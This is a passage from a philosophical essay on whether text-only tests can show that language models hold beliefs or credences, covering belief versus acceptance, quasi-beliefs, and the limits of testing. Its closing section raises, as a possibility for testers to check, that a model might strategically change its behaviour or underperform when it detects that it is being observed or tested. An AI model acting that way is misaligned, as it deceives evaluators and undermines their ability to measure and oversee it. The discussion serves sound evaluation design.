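This is better evidence for a role than any text-only test, because the researchers changed the internal state directly. It is weaker evidence for credences because, as Keeling and Street point out, a model might represent statements as true or false in a belief-like way without attaching a degree of confidence to them.

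### Whether to start with behaviour

Philosophers had a version of this dispute about people long before language models existed. Chalmers contrasts two accounts of how to interpret someone from scratch. Donald Davidson's interpreter works only from the person's behaviour, while David Lewis's starts with all the physical facts about the person and has to work out their beliefs, desires and meanings from those. A tester who has only text is in the position of Davidson's interpreter.

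Goldstein and Levinstein's view is closer to Lewis's. They argue that researchers have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to the models' internals. They focus on mental representations and accept that the evidence about dispositions to act is not decisive.

Friedman and Duede's main objection to current probes, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), is that they cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A lawyer, for example, may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. An accepted claim can guide behaviour, fit with other claims and appear across many subjects, so it could meet much the same criteria as a belief.

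Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes. A tester can check for this difference using only text, by asking for the composer's birth year once for a pub quiz and once for a monument. The chatbot might reasonably be slower to commit to an answer for the monument, but its confidence that the year is 1932 should stay the same because the evidence has not changed. If its stated confidence falls, that number behaves more like a measure of acceptance than of belief. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment more than correctness makes this a serious possibility.

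Friedman and Duede also argue that researchers can learn from behaviour what to look for inside a system. Their example from neuroscience is weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers first studied the fish using signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals mainly came from other fish, while prey produced narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools, and how much of the conversation the model is given.

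Friedman and Duede have the better case on belief and acceptance, since the difference lies in how a state responds to changing circumstances. The argument that models show too little behaviour has also weakened. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that language models only output text and do not plan over long periods, but models now carry out long tasks with tools. Even so, behaviour alone cannot directly show that one state causes both a stated confidence and a decision. Two separate mechanisms that learned from the same data could give matching results in every test, and researchers would have to intervene on the activations to tell them apart.

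### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that something is true if its behaviour can be interpreted, by a suitable method, as that of a system that believes it. Some philosophers hold that nothing more is needed for real belief. Chalmers's definition doesn't depend on whether they are right, so behaviour can establish that a system has a quasi-belief without settling that dispute.

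One can define quasi-credences in the same way. A model has them on the tested cases if its stated probabilities and decisions fit together as they would for a roughly rational agent who believed those probabilities. Yamin and colleagues test for approximately this, so a tester with access only to text can establish that a model has quasi-credences, even though they could not establish that it has credences.

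We learn little about what a system is like from finding that it has quasi-beliefs. Chalmers calls them "cheap" and gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which has a quasi-belief about the size of the apartment. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that the term then fails to capture what separates a modern language model from ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. Congdon also argues that a quasi-belief has limited use if one prompt can reverse it, as when a user tells a model to play a villain.

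The comparison with ELIZA is a fair criticism of "quasi-belief" as a theory of mind, but it matters less for testing. A tester can describe how many quasi-beliefs a system has, how well they fit together and how well they hold up under pressure, and ELIZA would do badly on all three. The villain example is a reason to attribute a quasi-belief to a model in a particular conversation rather than to the model in general. This fits Chalmers's view that the quasi-agent is tied to the memory of one conversation. It also means a confidence of 90% under one prompt may not be a stable property of the model.

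Unstable behaviour does not prove that a model has no beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses a "robustness strategy", in which critics show that a model's humanlike behaviour breaks down in some conditions. The strategy aims to undercut one reason for thinking that the model has a mind, but undercutting that reason would not show that the model lacks a mind.

### Limits from training and testing

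If a system has not been trained for calibration, a close match between its confidence and its accuracy is surprising, and an internal state that tracks accuracy would help explain it. But developers can train calibration directly. The training then explains the match, and the tester still has to find out what the system learned to track.

A commercial chatbot may also contain more than one model. Congdon mentions that some versions of GPT-5 send different prompts to different internal models. A developer could also have a separate program estimate the confidence and insert the number into the reply. A user could rely on that number just as well, but a tester could learn nothing from it about the state of the model that wrote the answer. Text-only tests measure the whole service, so the tester may not know which part produced the confidence.

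Finally, a system may perform differently depending on context, such as the apparent purpose of the work or whether it seems to be a test. Friedman and Duede raise the possibility that a system strategically changes its behaviour when it detects that someone is observing it. Weak performance therefore does not show that the system lacks an ability, just as an uninformative report does not show that it lacks information. Strong performance shows that the system has the ability, but not that it will use it in other contexts.

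A tester can check whether a system answers differently in different settings by asking the same questions in several of them, including some that resemble ordinary use, and comparing accuracy and calibration. Small differences take many questions to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, the tester needs about 200 questions in each setting. The system may also be responding to a cue that the tester did not think to vary, which the comparison would miss.
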